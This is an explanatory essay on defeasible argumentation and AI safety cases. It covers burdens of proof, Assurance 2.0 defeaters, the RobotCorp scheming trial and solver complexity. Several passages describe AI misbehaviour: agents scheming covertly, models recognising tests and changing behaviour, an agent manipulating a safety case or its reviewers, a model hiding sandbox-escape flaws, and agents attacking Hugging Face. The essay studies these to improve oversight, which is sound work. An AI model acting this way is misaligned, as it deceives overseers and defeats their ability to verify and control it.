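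Under preponderance, the burden of proof matters only when the two weights are exactly equal. It would make no difference here, since the claim of unacceptable risk wins whichever side bears the burden. Under the stricter standard, neither side can prove its case for 55% of all possible pairs of weights. Real disputes will not be spread evenly over those pairs, but a demanding standard makes the burden much more important.

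The main reason to put the burden of proof on developers is their access to evidence. Gordon and colleagues cite the general principle that the party with better access to evidence should produce it. A developer has the model's weights, training data and unpublished test results, while a critic may have only the public version of the product.

The relative harm of the two possible mistakes can also favour this allocation. If releasing a dangerous system would be twenty times as harmful as withholding a safe one, release has the lower expected harm only when the probability of danger is below 1/21, or about 4.8%. For a minor update, the two harms may be similar, and the threshold would be about 50%. However, this calculation needs probabilities, so a regulator cannot use the weights 0.6 and 0.5 in it.

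The case for putting the burden on critics is that it is hard to prove a negative. Gordon and colleagues note that it is easier to produce an instance of a witness's unreliable behaviour than to prove there has never been one. Similarly, one transcript of a model helping with a cyberattack is evidence of danger, but no number of harmless transcripts proves that the model will never help with one. Critics who did not have to produce evidence could also delay every system indefinitely, including systems that would prevent harm.

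The law offers a compromise by separating the burden of production (providing enough evidence to raise an issue) from the burden of persuasion (convincing the court in the end). In an example that Gordon and colleagues set in California, a defendant accused of murder pleads self-defence and meets his burden of production by calling a witness who says that the victim attacked him with a knife. Another witness then says that the defendant had time to run away. If the two testimonies are equally strong, the self-defence claim succeeds in a criminal trial, where the prosecution must disprove it, but fails in a civil trial, where the defendant must prove it.

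One possible rule for AI would require a critic to produce some evidence of a specific hazard, after which the developer would have to persuade the regulator that the risk is acceptable. The developer would not have to rule out every imaginable danger, and critics could win without access to the model's weights. This seems better than giving either side the whole burden of proof, as long as developers must publish enough test results for critics to find hazards. A safety case demands more of the developer, who has to argue for safety before anyone objects.

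Someone still has to choose the proof standard for each claim. Programs can now do this when they convert essays into Carneades graphs, but *CAF-Gen* (Baba and Chudziak, 2026) reports that there is no large set of correct answers for checking their choices.

### Six questions about expert opinion

Carneades uses the philosopher Douglas Walton's theory of argumentation schemes. A scheme is a common pattern of defeasible argument, paired with critical questions to ask about any argument that follows it. In the scheme for expert opinion, a claim is plausible because an expert in the relevant field asserts it.

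Suppose someone argues that the risk from AI is about 5%, citing *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 who had published at leading AI venues. Headlines reported that these researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The 5% is a median, so about half the respondents gave that figure or a higher one for outcomes as bad as extinction.

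| Critical question | Type | Applied to the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Is the source credible as an expert? | Assumption | Do publications in AI make someone a credible forecaster? |
| Is the source an expert in the right field? | Ordinary premise | Is human extinction within the field of AI research? |
| Does the testimony imply the claim? | Ordinary premise | Does a median answer support a claim about the actual risk? |
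| Is the source reliable? | Exception | Have the respondents' forecasts been unreliable? |
| Do other experts agree? | Exception | Do other qualified groups give very different figures? |
| Does the claim rest on evidence? | Assumption | What did the respondents base their answers on? |

The person who cites the survey has to support the ordinary premises even if nobody questions them. A critic can challenge the two assumptions just by asking about them, but has to provide evidence for the two exceptions. Gordon and colleagues classified the premises this way because experts are generally credible and usually have evidence for what they say, and because it is hard to prove that an expert has never been unreliable. They add that the choice depends on the domain.

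Critics have some evidence of unreliability. In a passage quoted by IFLScience, the survey reports that researchers expected human-level performance 13 to 48 years sooner than a similar group had fourteen months earlier, depending on how the question was worded. The change may have been reasonable, since OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The effect of the wording is harder to excuse, because a question's wording is not evidence about AI. But this evidence concerns dates, so it weakens the 5% figure only if judgements about extinction are similarly unstable.

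Survey methods are also open to dispute. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the researcher who led the survey replies to objections and argues that people underestimate its robustness because of misunderstandings. She ran it again in 2024, so the 2023 answers are no longer the latest evidence of what researchers think.

The objection that these experts have never shown skill at long-range forecasting could be raised under either of two questions. It succeeds as a challenge to their credibility until someone shows that they have such skill, but it fails as a claim that they are unreliable, because lacking a track record doesn't show that they forecast badly. Gordon and colleagues' reason for making reliability an exception is weak here, because a critic can look up a witness's past lies but cannot yet find out whether a forecast about the next century was wrong. For such forecasts, forecasting skill is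 better treated as an assumption, so that those who rely on the experts must support it when asked. This also applies to experts who predict that AI will be safe.

### Graded labels for claims about cancer

Researchers applied defeasible reasoning to risk long before the current debate about AI. McBurney and Parsons (2000), in *Risk Agoras*, formalised debates about whether a chemical causes cancer. Evidence from tissue cultures, animals, human populations and comparisons with known carcinogens can conflict, so they wanted a record of the arguments on each side. Participants can assert a claim, ask for the argument behind it, contest any premise or inference, narrow a claim or withdraw it. After each move, the system labels every claim:

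- **Open:** nobody has given an argument for it.
- **Supported:** someone has given an argument for it.
- **Plausible:** someone has given an argument whose premises are consistent.
- **Probable:** in addition, nobody has given an argument against the conclusion.
- **Confirmed:** in addition, nobody has given an argument against a premise.
- **Certain:** the claim is a logical truth.

In their example, one participant argues that chemical X causes cancer in humans because it does so in rats. The claim immediately goes from Open to Confirmed. A second participant replies that X occurs naturally in the human body and that naturally occurring chemicals do not cause cancer. Both the claim and its denial are now Plausible. Another participant points out that X also occurs naturally in rats, in which it does cause cancer, so the second participant's general premise is false. The claim and its denial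 both stay Plausible.

The last step shows a weakness of the labels. In Dung's theory, the reply about rats would defeat the argument that X is harmless, and the original argument would be acceptable again. Under McBurney and Parsons's rules, the label depends only on whether anyone has given an opposing argument, not on whether that argument has survived. Objections to an inference don't affect the labels either. If someone contested the step from rats to humans, perhaps the most obvious weak point, the claim would stay Confirmed as long as nobody attacked the conclusion or a premise. For the same reason, AI++ would be Confirmed based on A alone, even after someone had used D to attack A's inference.

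The labels still show readers whether a claim has faced any opposition, but they do not determine what to do when a claim and its denial are both Plausible. McBurney and Parsons recognised that deciding whether to ban a chemical would also require values for the possible consequences and a qualitative theory of decision, which they left to later work.

### Ranking rights under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires public bodies and some private companies to assess how a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights before they use it. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) outlines a method for such assessments. An assessor lists the situations in which the system might operate, notes which rights each one promotes or demotes, and ranks the rights that conflict. For instance, a system that awards scholarships by income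 without students' consent promotes social assistance but demotes privacy.

One approach treats rights as defeasible rules. For example, privacy counts against police use of facial recognition unless the system demonstrably improves public safety and there is no less intrusive alternative. Safeguards such as bias audits are also necessary, and later evidence of bias can defeat the justification. In effect, this puts the burden of proof on the police. The assessor resolves each conflict through "definitional balancing", stating a rule that also covers future cases of the same kind.

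Ferrigno and colleagues also propose a score. If *y* rights are ranked, a chosen right in position *x* adds *y*/*x* to the score, and a demoted right in position *x* subtracts *y*/*x*. Their example is a system trained on clinical data without consent during a lethal pandemic, which demotes privacy and promotes public health. They rank privacy first, but because the situation demotes it, the method chooses public health. Public health adds 2/2 and privacy subtracts 2/1, so the score is −1. If public health ranked first, the score would be 2/1 − 2/2 = +1. The sign therefore depends on the ranking, which the assessor has to justify before calculating the score.

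The score also treats a trivial loss of privacy like a severe one, and a remote possibility like a near certainty. Ferrigno and colleagues include likelihood and severity in their general account of risk, but neither appears in the formula. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) argues that protecting rights and quantifying risk are compatible, since the Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm. It reads the Act as treating some impacts as unacceptable whatever their probability, and says that where probability matters, it can be considered after an initial judgement of severity. A revised score could also assess severity first and then probability.

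Ferrigno and colleagues left the full formal model, its semantics and the algorithms for automated assessment to future work. None of the eight steps in their method specifies who must prove that a system demotes a right or how strong the proof must be, so an assessor would have to add a burden and a standard of proof to use the method in a contested case.

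## Defeaters in safety cases for frontier AI

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of safety cases for AI, dates the formal method to 1965 in the UK nuclear industry. Since 2024, researchers have been adapting it to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They record objections, called defeaters, inside the argument.

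### Claims, arguments and evidence

A common notation for safety cases, Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE), has three main parts. A claim is a statement about the world, evidence supports the most specific claims, and an argument connects a claim to the subclaims or evidence that support it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) uses CAE to show how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber ability. This is an inability argument, meaning an argument that a system cannot do something even without safeguards. A control argument is that the system cannot do it with the existing safeguards, and a trustworthiness argument is that the system could do it but consistently will not.

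The top claim, C1.1, is that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Two sub-claims support it:

- C2.1: The system would not make attackers more effective at conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
- C2.2: The system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

This step is a decomposition, which splits a claim into parts. It works only if the parts cover the whole claim, and CAE records that assumption as a side-claim attached to the argument. Another kind of step, substitution, replaces a claim with one about something similar. For instance, a developer can argue that a system is bad at finding vulnerabilities by showing that it fails a set of test tasks. The side-claim is that the tasks and test conditions are representative of real ones.

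To support C2.1, developers describe specific risks, each with an attacker, a way of causing harm and a target. In one example, the AI system helps a technical non-expert attack critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Developers then choose proxy tasks, such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system, and measure the AI system's performance on them. The lowest-level claim might be that the AI system did not score above the apprentice baseline on a set of vulnerability tasks.

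Goemans and colleagues select the easiest attacks because a system that cannot help with those is unlikely to cause serious concern elsewhere. This saves work, but the inference is defeasible. A model might fail beginner-level tasks because it uses the tools poorly, yet notice subtle flaws in source code that most experts would miss. In the template, a developer would record this possibility as a defeater, a reason the evidence offered for a claim may not support it. Goemans and colleagues want defeaters recorded because they show how the case could fail and where it needs further safeguards.

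C2.2 is harder to support because nobody can test for an unknown kind of attack. The template relies instead on evidence that the developer will monitor for novel attacks, revise the safety case if any appear, and respond effectively. Feakins and colleagues object that the template links this evidence directly to C2.2, with no argument connecting them. I think this omission matters beyond notation. Monitoring shows that a developer would probably notice a novel attack, not that there will be none, and writing out the argument would have exposed this gap. A developer could close it by weakening C2.2 to say that the developer would stop a novel attack before it did unacceptable harm. The seven-day limit that Barrett and colleagues examined in 2025 is a claim of this kind.

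### From deployment to training

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases start too late. Most are made at deployment and rely on tests having revealed no dangerous behaviour. An aircraft engine, by comparison, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because test flights ended without a crash. Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to begin with development and continue until the system is retired. It might cover, for example, changes to a model's early training that limit its ability to help with chemical or biological weapons.

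They also state the complaint as an undercutting defeater. Researchers justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in other dangerous industries, such as nuclear power. But if AI developers leave out the techniques those industries rely on, the success of safety cases there is no reason to expect them to succeed with AI.

The comparison with aviation has limits. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers specify an aircraft's behaviour in advance, whereas developers discover a model's abilities after training it. If a company builds a product on another company's model, that model may also change without notice. Safety cases for AI therefore have to rely more on test results than those for aircraft do. This is a reason to write the safety case early and revise it often, as Feakins and colleagues largely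 recommend.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for how well it does its tasks. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines do not cover deployment. They call for developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds at which such recognition blocks further progress.

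The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that, under OpenAI's proposed principles, several senior managers would review each safety case and any of them could veto the training run. A veto works like an unanswered attack in Dung's theory, where one such attack is enough to defeat an argument. But unless reviewers must also record their reasons, the developers have no objection to answer.

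By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. A model must now pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release. Feakins and colleagues object to separate safety cases for separate stages because decisions at one stage affect the risks at others, and these two reviews only partly address that objection.

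OpenAI's leaders then proposed that all companies in the industry demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to exceed a set capability limit, according to the Greek publication InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. His concession undercuts any argument that a model needs no new safeguards because its perplexity is still within the limit. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

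### Refuting the reasons for doubt

In 1620, Francis Bacon proposed establishing a scientific theory by refuting all the reasons it might be false. Eliminative argumentation applies this idea to safety cases. Engineers try to refute the claim that a system is unsafe, rather than support the claim that it is safe, and their confidence grows as they remove reasons for doubt. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) illustrates the method with a newly installed electric light. A conventional argument would show that the bulb, the switch and the wiring all work, while an eliminative argument starts from the claim that the light is faulty, lists the possible causes and rules them out.

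Both arguments depend on a complete list. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the light works, a 19% chance of a fault in one of the three listed parts, and a 1% chance of a fault that nobody listed. Ruling out the listed faults raises the chance that the light works to 80/81, or almost 99%. For a new AI model, the share of unlisted faults could be much larger. If the chance of safety is 80% and listed and unlisted hazards each have a 10% chance, ruling out every listed hazard raises the chance of safety only to 80/90, or about 89%. To raise it further, someone has to think of new reasons for doubt. The premise ¬Blocked in the amplification argument has the same weakness.

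### The rules of Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, the framework behind natural language deductivism, gives every claim one of three values: true, false or unsupported. It has two kinds of defeater, exact and exploratory. An exact defeater is the negation of the claim it targets. An exploratory defeater records any other doubt, however vague, and can target a claim, an argument, a piece of evidence or another defeater. The table shows how a defeater's value affects the claim it challenges.

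| Value of the defeater | Claim with an exploratory defeater | Claim with an exact defeater |
|---|---|---|
| True | unsupported | false |
| Unsupported | unsupported | unsupported |
| False | unaffected | true |

A doubt that nobody has investigated counts as unsupported, so it makes its target unsupported too. The claims above the target then become unsupported as well, because a claim normally needs all its sub-claims and its side-claim to be true. A false sub-claim also leaves the claim above it unsupported rather than false, because the failure of one argument for a claim doesn't show that the claim is false.

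Suppose engineers make a case that a light is OK because its bulb, switch and wiring work, with the side-claim that nothing else matters. A reviewer attaches an exploratory defeater to the side-claim because parts that work now may soon fail. An exact defeater refutes this worry for the bulb, with evidence that it is a long-life LED. Nobody has investigated the switch or the wiring, so the reviewer's defeater and the claim that the light is OK both remain unsupported. The engineers should extend the case to cover future failures.

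*Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires that every exploratory defeater eventually be either refuted or accepted as a residual risk. If an investigation confirms a defeater, the engineers change the argument or the system until the defeater no longer applies. They can keep the defeater as a comment so that later reviewers with the same doubt can see how it was resolved. A defeater accepted as a residual risk gets the value "false" even though nobody has refuted it. Accepting it requires a written justification that the risk is tolerable, and no program can determine whether that justification is adequate.

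The published rules do not quite let an eliminative argument succeed. The claim that the light is faulty is true if any listed cause is true, and otherwise unsupported. Ruling out every cause therefore leaves both this claim and the claim that the light is OK unsupported. Bloomfield and colleagues grant that "false" could legitimately pass upward when the sub-claims together are equivalent to the claim above them, but their tool doesn't do this because it doesn't interpret the wording of claims. They recommend adding an exact defeater instead, which here would bring back the conventional argument that all three parts work.

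### Open defeaters and undecided arguments

In Dung's theory, an unanswered objection causes its target to be rejected, but in Assurance 2.0, an objection that nobody has investigated only leaves its target unsupported. An attack graph can produce a similar effect by representing the objection as a question that attacks both itself and the claim, which leaves the claim undecided.

The labels "undecided" and "unsupported" still mean different things. An argument is undecided because the recorded attacks do not settle a conflict between arguments, whereas a claim is unsupported because the engineers have more work to do. If the defeater is true, they must revise the case or the system. If the defeater is itself unsupported, they must finish investigating it.

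The amplification example shows how much the rules differ. The table assumes each argument has enough evidence to count as true if unchallenged.

| Arguments in the record | A in Dung's theory | A, if all defeaters are exploratory | A, if P is an exact defeater of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | in | true | true |
| A, D | out | unsupported | unsupported |
| A, D, P | in | unsupported | true |
| A, D, P, C | out | unsupported | unsupported |

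With exploratory defeaters alone, A never recovers from D, because P can cast doubt on D but cannot refute it. This suits the thin evidence for P better than Dung's full reinstatement, and it prevents people from dismissing an objection just by replying last. If P is an exact defeater, A recovers, but the tool then ignores any evidence for D, including Thorstad's figures on research productivity. P is also not strictly the negation of D, since gains in design ability could be more than proportionate.

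As with self-attacking questions, anyone can keep a case open by adding doubts. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this because they want to find the contested parts of a case so that engineers can fix them, not to settle contested claims. This makes sense for a light or a control system, but nobody can change the returns to intelligence so that D no longer applies, and A could therefore stay unsupported indefinitely.

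### Seventeen open defeaters

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a trial safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI coding agent to write product code, and the case addresses the risk of scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues its own aims. The team started from an inability argument by Google DeepMind that relied on tests of the model's stealth and its awareness of its own situation.

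They listed 18 defeaters. Eleven concern the inability argument, four concern RobotCorp's controls, and three concern the structure of the case. One no longer mattered because the team had replaced the claim it targeted, and the other 17 remained unresolved. The table gives examples.

| Category | Defeater | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | A model that recognises a test could change its behaviour | high |
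| Inability | The claims about stealth and about awareness rest on the same test method | high |
| Inability | Tools, memory and accumulated context could add stealth that the tested model lacked | high |
| Inability | Human baselines are noisy, and the comparison reverses on two of the five tasks | moderate |
| Structural | Nobody has derived the safety target of 1 in 10,000 | moderate |
| Structural | Continued use of the agent may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways | high |

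The four inability defeaters in the table undercut the tests but are not evidence that the agent is dangerous. The first has high severity for the inability argument but does not apply to the control arguments, which depend on catching harmful code regardless of how the agent performed in tests.

The number of open defeaters is therefore a poor measure of safety. Barrett and colleagues plan to remove the inability argument in a future version, which would drop eleven defeaters without resolving any of them. Removing it is reasonable because the case would no longer depend on doubtful tests, but the case would then rest on the controls, which have two high-severity defeaters. The agent may act faster than its overseers can respond, and the four properties the controls depend on may share a failure mode.

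Goemans and colleagues avoided the defeater about the target of 1 in 10,000 by not setting a number. They thought that nobody can yet reliably evaluate quantitative risk thresholds for frontier AI, and that setting one would suggest more rigour than exists. Without a number, however, people can disagree about what "unacceptable" means.

The defeater about employees is harder to resolve. It targets the side-claim that RobotCorp has identified all residual risks, and Barrett and colleagues say that neither more evidence nor a better argument can solve it. Under Assurance 2.0's rules, RobotCorp cannot close the case while this defeater remains, because a high-severity risk is not negligible. RobotCorp could make a weaker claim, for example that it has identified the risks for the three months the case covers and will then check for risks again.

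The exercise changed the decision facing RobotCorp's managers from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep investing in controls and in the safety case. Barrett and colleagues also doubt that inability arguments will remain viable for the most capable models. They cite the stealth and situational awareness of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

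### Adding up the doubts

Even a safety case with no open defeaters leaves some doubt, because people can wrongly judge that they have refuted one. In 2025, Barrett and colleagues calculated that an argument with seven components needs about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. They got this figure both by multiplying the confidences, which assumes the components are independent, and by adding up the doubts, where doubt is one minus confidence. Both methods assume that the argument fails if any component does.

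Independent lines of support would ease the requirement, as Barrett and colleagues suggest. Suppose a developer has two arguments of seven components each, either of which would be enough alone. If the arguments fail independently, 95% confidence overall requires only about 78% in each argument, and so about 96.4% in each component. With a 3% chance that some shared flaw ruins both arguments, each component needs about 97.8%. If that chance is above 5%, the developer cannot reach 95%. RobotCorp's defeater about a single test method behind two claims concerns this kind of shared flaw.

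Under Assurance 2.0's default rules, adding a second argument for a claim lowers the calculated confidence in it. Bloomfield and colleagues require both arguments to succeed, even when either would be enough, because otherwise a developer could finish one and neglect the other. The rules then add the doubts about the two arguments, so two arguments with 80% confidence each give 60%, whereas they should give 96% if they are independent. Users can correct the figure by hand.

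Confidence in a claim is also different from a probability within the claim. Barrett and colleagues compare a developer to a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and has been right 19 times out of 20. A developer can have little confidence that a system poses no cyber risk, but more confidence that the probability of harm above a certain size is below some figure. The second claim is weaker but usually more useful for deciding whether to deploy the system, because it gives an upper limit on the probability of such harm.

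Barrett and colleagues estimated confidence in the individual components using a variation of the Delphi method, in which experts typically make forecasts, see each other's reasoning and revise. They used language models as the experts, and describe the procedure as reproducible and potentially more transparent than asking people. But a reproducible estimate can still be wrong, and models trained on similar text may share errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to quantify confidence at all, though they thought trying to do so could improve a safety case. For example, a team deciding which defeaters to investigate first can consider an estimate of how likely each is to succeed, along with the damage it would do and the work needed to resolve it.

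### Querying a safety case

A large safety case may have too many claims for a person to trace the effect of every open defeater. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) translates safety cases into logic programs for s(CASP), a solver that starts from a query and works backward to the facts. For each statement, the person writing the case specifies an object, a property and an environment. Evidence becomes facts, arguments become rules, and the top claim becomes a query.

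In the version that Bloomfield and colleagues describe, the rule for an ordinary claim has this form:

```
parent_claim :- subclaims, sideclaims, -defeater.
```

The minus sign in "-defeater" means that the condition holds only if the program can derive that the defeater is false, so an open doubt blocks the claim. Under negation as failure, the condition "not defeater" would let the claim pass despite a doubt that nobody had investigated. If nobody has entered a defeater against a claim, the translation omits the condition and the claim passes, just as an unattacked argument is accepted in Dung's theory.

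Murugesan and colleagues demonstrated the method on ArduCopter, open-source autopilot software for drones, in a case about autonomous surveillance missions. The first query asks whether the top claim follows from the arguments and evidence with no unresolved defeater. If it doesn't, a second query asks for the negation of the claim, and the solver lists the defeaters responsible. Other queries test the following properties:

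- **Consistency:** no object has properties that the author has declared incompatible, such as having no vulnerabilities and having residual security risks.
- **Adequacy:** an object has every property that a claim requires. The drone's software, for instance, had to meet its intent, be correct and be innocuous.
- **Completeness:** every object of a given type has a certain property.
- **Correct use of theories:** the author has properly filled in any reusable argument templates, which Assurance 2.0 calls theories, and has not combined templates that conflict.

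In the drone case, the completeness query found that the security assessment was not recorded as complete, an omission a tired reviewer could easily miss. Users also gave positive feedback on larger case studies in avionics and nuclear power, but a count of the faults the program found and missed would be better evidence.

The environment field may be the most useful part for AI. If a developer tests a model without tools and then deploys it with tools and memory, a program could report that the evidence and the claim concern different environments. Such a program would have automatically detected the RobotCorp defeater about tools and memory, provided someone had recorded the two environments as different. It cannot detect from the record that a test was unrealistic, and it recognizes two properties as incompatible only if someone has written a rule against combining them.

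### Language models as critics

These programs trace the effects of doubts that people have already written down, so someone still has to find the doubts. The RobotCorp team found doubts by checking the logic of the case, reviewing known defeaters of the DeepMind argument, brainstorming, and following the CAE rules as they drafted. The 2025 paper on confidence recommends that developers also bring in outside "red-teamers" to look for flaws in the safety case.

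Language models have taken on a larger role in finding defeaters. In 2024, Murugesan and colleagues used them only to extract objects, properties and environments from sentences, and described even this support as limited. By November 2026, OpenAI had teams of its strongest models continuously trying to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries and contact agents meant to be isolated from them. Each success is evidence against the claim that the containment works, so these models find defeaters by experiment, without having to read the safety case.

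It is safer to have a language model propose defeaters than judge whether they have been refuted, because a bad proposal wastes a reviewer's time, while wrongly accepting a refutation can lead to the approval of an unsafe system. However, a model with aims of its own may have reason not to report a flaw that would help it pursue them, so its failure to report a way out of a sandbox is weak evidence that none exists.

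The RobotCorp study treats interference with the safety case as a risk in its own right. An agent inside a company could manipulate the case, influence its reviewers, or make the argument too complicated for the people who have to approve it. Barrett and colleagues therefore propose that decision-makers demonstrate their understanding by explaining the case, reasoning from it, making predictions, challenging it and revising it. They designed tests of these abilities but have not yet tried them on anyone.

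Developers could test a model's honesty as a critic by planting known flaws in a safety case and counting how many it reports. But a model that recognised the test could report the planted flaws and leave out the real ones.

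## What a machine can check, and what it cannot

A fixed program finds only the kinds of flaw that someone has defined in advance, but it cannot withhold a flaw it has found, whereas a language model with aims of its own might. The program can confirm that an argument graph is well formed, compute which arguments a reasoner may accept, look for contradictions among the accepted conclusions, and find the single changes that would alter the result. The order of these checks matters because there is little point in computing what follows from a graph with broken links, or in varying a result that is already contradictory.

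### Well-formed graphs

An argument graph is well formed if every item has the parts it needs, no two items share a name, and every link connects items in the record. Some formats also forbid cycles. Breaking one of these conditions can change a verdict. Suppose D (diminishing returns) attacks A (amplification), and P (proportionality) attacks D, but someone mistypes P's attack as an attack by Q. There is no argument Q, so nothing defeats D. A program that doesn't check names will report that A is out when it should be in.

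In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) compared a fixed program with a language model at finding such errors. They took 112 argument graphs of three to ten nodes, which people had already drawn for short texts, and converted them to the format of Carneades, the system with burdens of proof. They then damaged copies of the graphs, each in one of four ways: removing a required field, duplicating a name, pointing a link at something that did not exist, or making arguments support each other in a circle. The language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, examined each of the 404 damaged graphs and 112 originals three times.

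| | Fixed program | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged graphs it flagged at least once | all | 96% to 100%, depending on the damage |
| Correct graphs it objected to | none | 9.8% |
| Correct graphs on which its verdict changed between identical runs | none | 6.2% |
| Median time per graph | about 1 millisecond | about 2.8 seconds |

The program's results are perfect by construction, because it had accepted all the originals before the test and the researchers kept a damaged copy only if the program reported the intended damage. The table therefore measures only the model's performance. It shows that a model can find nearly every error and still be poor at screening graphs, since returning every flagged graph for revision would send back about one correct graph in ten.

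The model flagged 13.8% of the correct graphs that contained exceptions as faulty, and 5.6% of those that didn't. It sometimes mistook a premise that blocks an argument for one that supports it. An exception in Carneades functions as an undercutting defeater, so this error would be common in disputes about AI risk, where many objections are undercutters. The model may also do worse on larger graphs, because other studies have found that language models reason less reliably about them.

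A fixed program cannot check a property that nobody has specified. When the same model wrote Carneades graphs itself, it always used permitted values for the statement type and the proof standard, because the format listed them. The format did not list the permitted argument schemes, such as argument from expert opinion, and in 24 of the 112 graphs the model entered something that is not a scheme, for example "undercutter_argument". If the format listed the schemes, a program could find these errors.

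Rules about form can also settle a dispute by accident. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) describe a program that uses a language model to turn a text into a graph. The program starts from the main conclusion and uses the model to find statements that support or attack it. It then does the same for each of those statements, using only statements it has not yet placed, so this step can never create a cycle. Their reason is that a premise cannot get independent support from its own conclusion.

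That is a good reason to forbid circles of support, but it doesn't apply to attacks. Suppose a text's main conclusion is A, and P and C (the complexity brake) attack each other. The program would place D under A, P under D and C under P, and could not then record P's attack on C. If someone computed the grounded extension of this graph, A would be out, but with both attacks recorded it would be undecided.

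### Which arguments are acceptable

The time a program needs to compute acceptance depends on the question, and the table gives the worst case for several systems. Järvisalo, Lehtonen and Niskanen list the results for Dung's extensions in *ICCMA 2023*. The other two are standard results about the logics concerned.

| Question | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|
| Does the grounded extension contain this argument? | polynomial time |
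| Is this statement provable in propositional defeasible logic? | polynomial time |
| Does some preferred extension contain this argument? | NP-complete |
| Does every stable extension contain this argument? | coNP-complete |
| Does every preferred extension contain this argument? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does every extension of a propositional default theory contain this statement? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

- *Polynomial time* means that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the size of the record.
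- In *NP*, every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time.
- In *coNP*, every "no" answer has such a proof.
- In *Π₂ᵖ*, every "no" answer has a short proof, but checking that proof may itself require solving a problem in NP or coNP.

A problem is complete for a class if it is as hard as any problem in the class. Nobody knows a method for NP-complete problems that avoids exponential time in the worst case.

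The amplification example shows where the levels come from. Suppose P and C attack each other. To prove that some preferred extension contains A, it is enough to produce the set {P, A}. A program can quickly confirm that this set is conflict-free and attacks every argument that attacks its members, and Dung showed that every such set is part of a preferred extension. To prove that some preferred extension lacks A, one can produce {C, D}, but a program must then confirm that no larger admissible set contains it, which requires another search.

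Default logic reaches the same level for a different reason. Just testing whether a justification is consistent with the rest of the record can be NP-complete when the record contains complex formulas. The defaults for the amplification example contain only simple statements and their negations, so the consistency test is trivial and the sceptical question drops to coNP.

A typical framework may be easier to solve than the worst case. The International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA) tests solvers every two years. Most solvers translate a framework into a formula and give it to a Boolean satisfiability program, which looks for truth values that make the formula true. The formula might have one variable per argument and require, for example, that no argument is in unless all its attackers are out. The 329 frameworks in the 2023 competition had between 100 and 2.5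 million arguments, averaging almost 30,000.

According to Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner, in *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation*, the 2025 competition used 322 frameworks with at least 100 arguments each. Solvers had 20 minutes of processor time per question, and an unanswered question counted as 40 minutes. In ICCMA's *Results and Data*, the best solver for sceptical preferred acceptance, the hardest problem about Dung's extensions in the table, averaged 127 seconds. At that average, it can have failed on at most 17 of the 322 questions, even if it answered the rest instantly.

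On these frameworks, the answers to the hard question and the easy one also rarely differed. The solver HARPER++ computes only the grounded extension and answers "yes" to the sceptical preferred question if the argument is in it. A "yes" is always right, because every preferred extension contains the grounded one, but a "no" can be wrong. HARPER++ was right on 300 of the 329 frameworks in 2023 and 304 of the 322 in 2025.

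The benchmarks consist mostly of random graphs, translated planning problems and traffic networks, so they provide little evidence of how real disputes are structured. But they show that size is unlikely to be a problem for maps that people draw by hand. The AI Impacts list, for instance, has thirty entries.

The number of arguments can become a problem when a program builds them itself, as in ASPIC+. If an argument has a chain of steps and the record contains two alternative rules for each step, every step doubles the number of distinct arguments for the final conclusion. Ten steps give 1,024 arguments, and twenty steps give more than a million from only forty rules. Solvers for assumption-based argumentation can avoid listing them all by working with sets of assumptions. In the fragment that the competition uses, the worst-case complexity is then the same as for Dung's frameworks.

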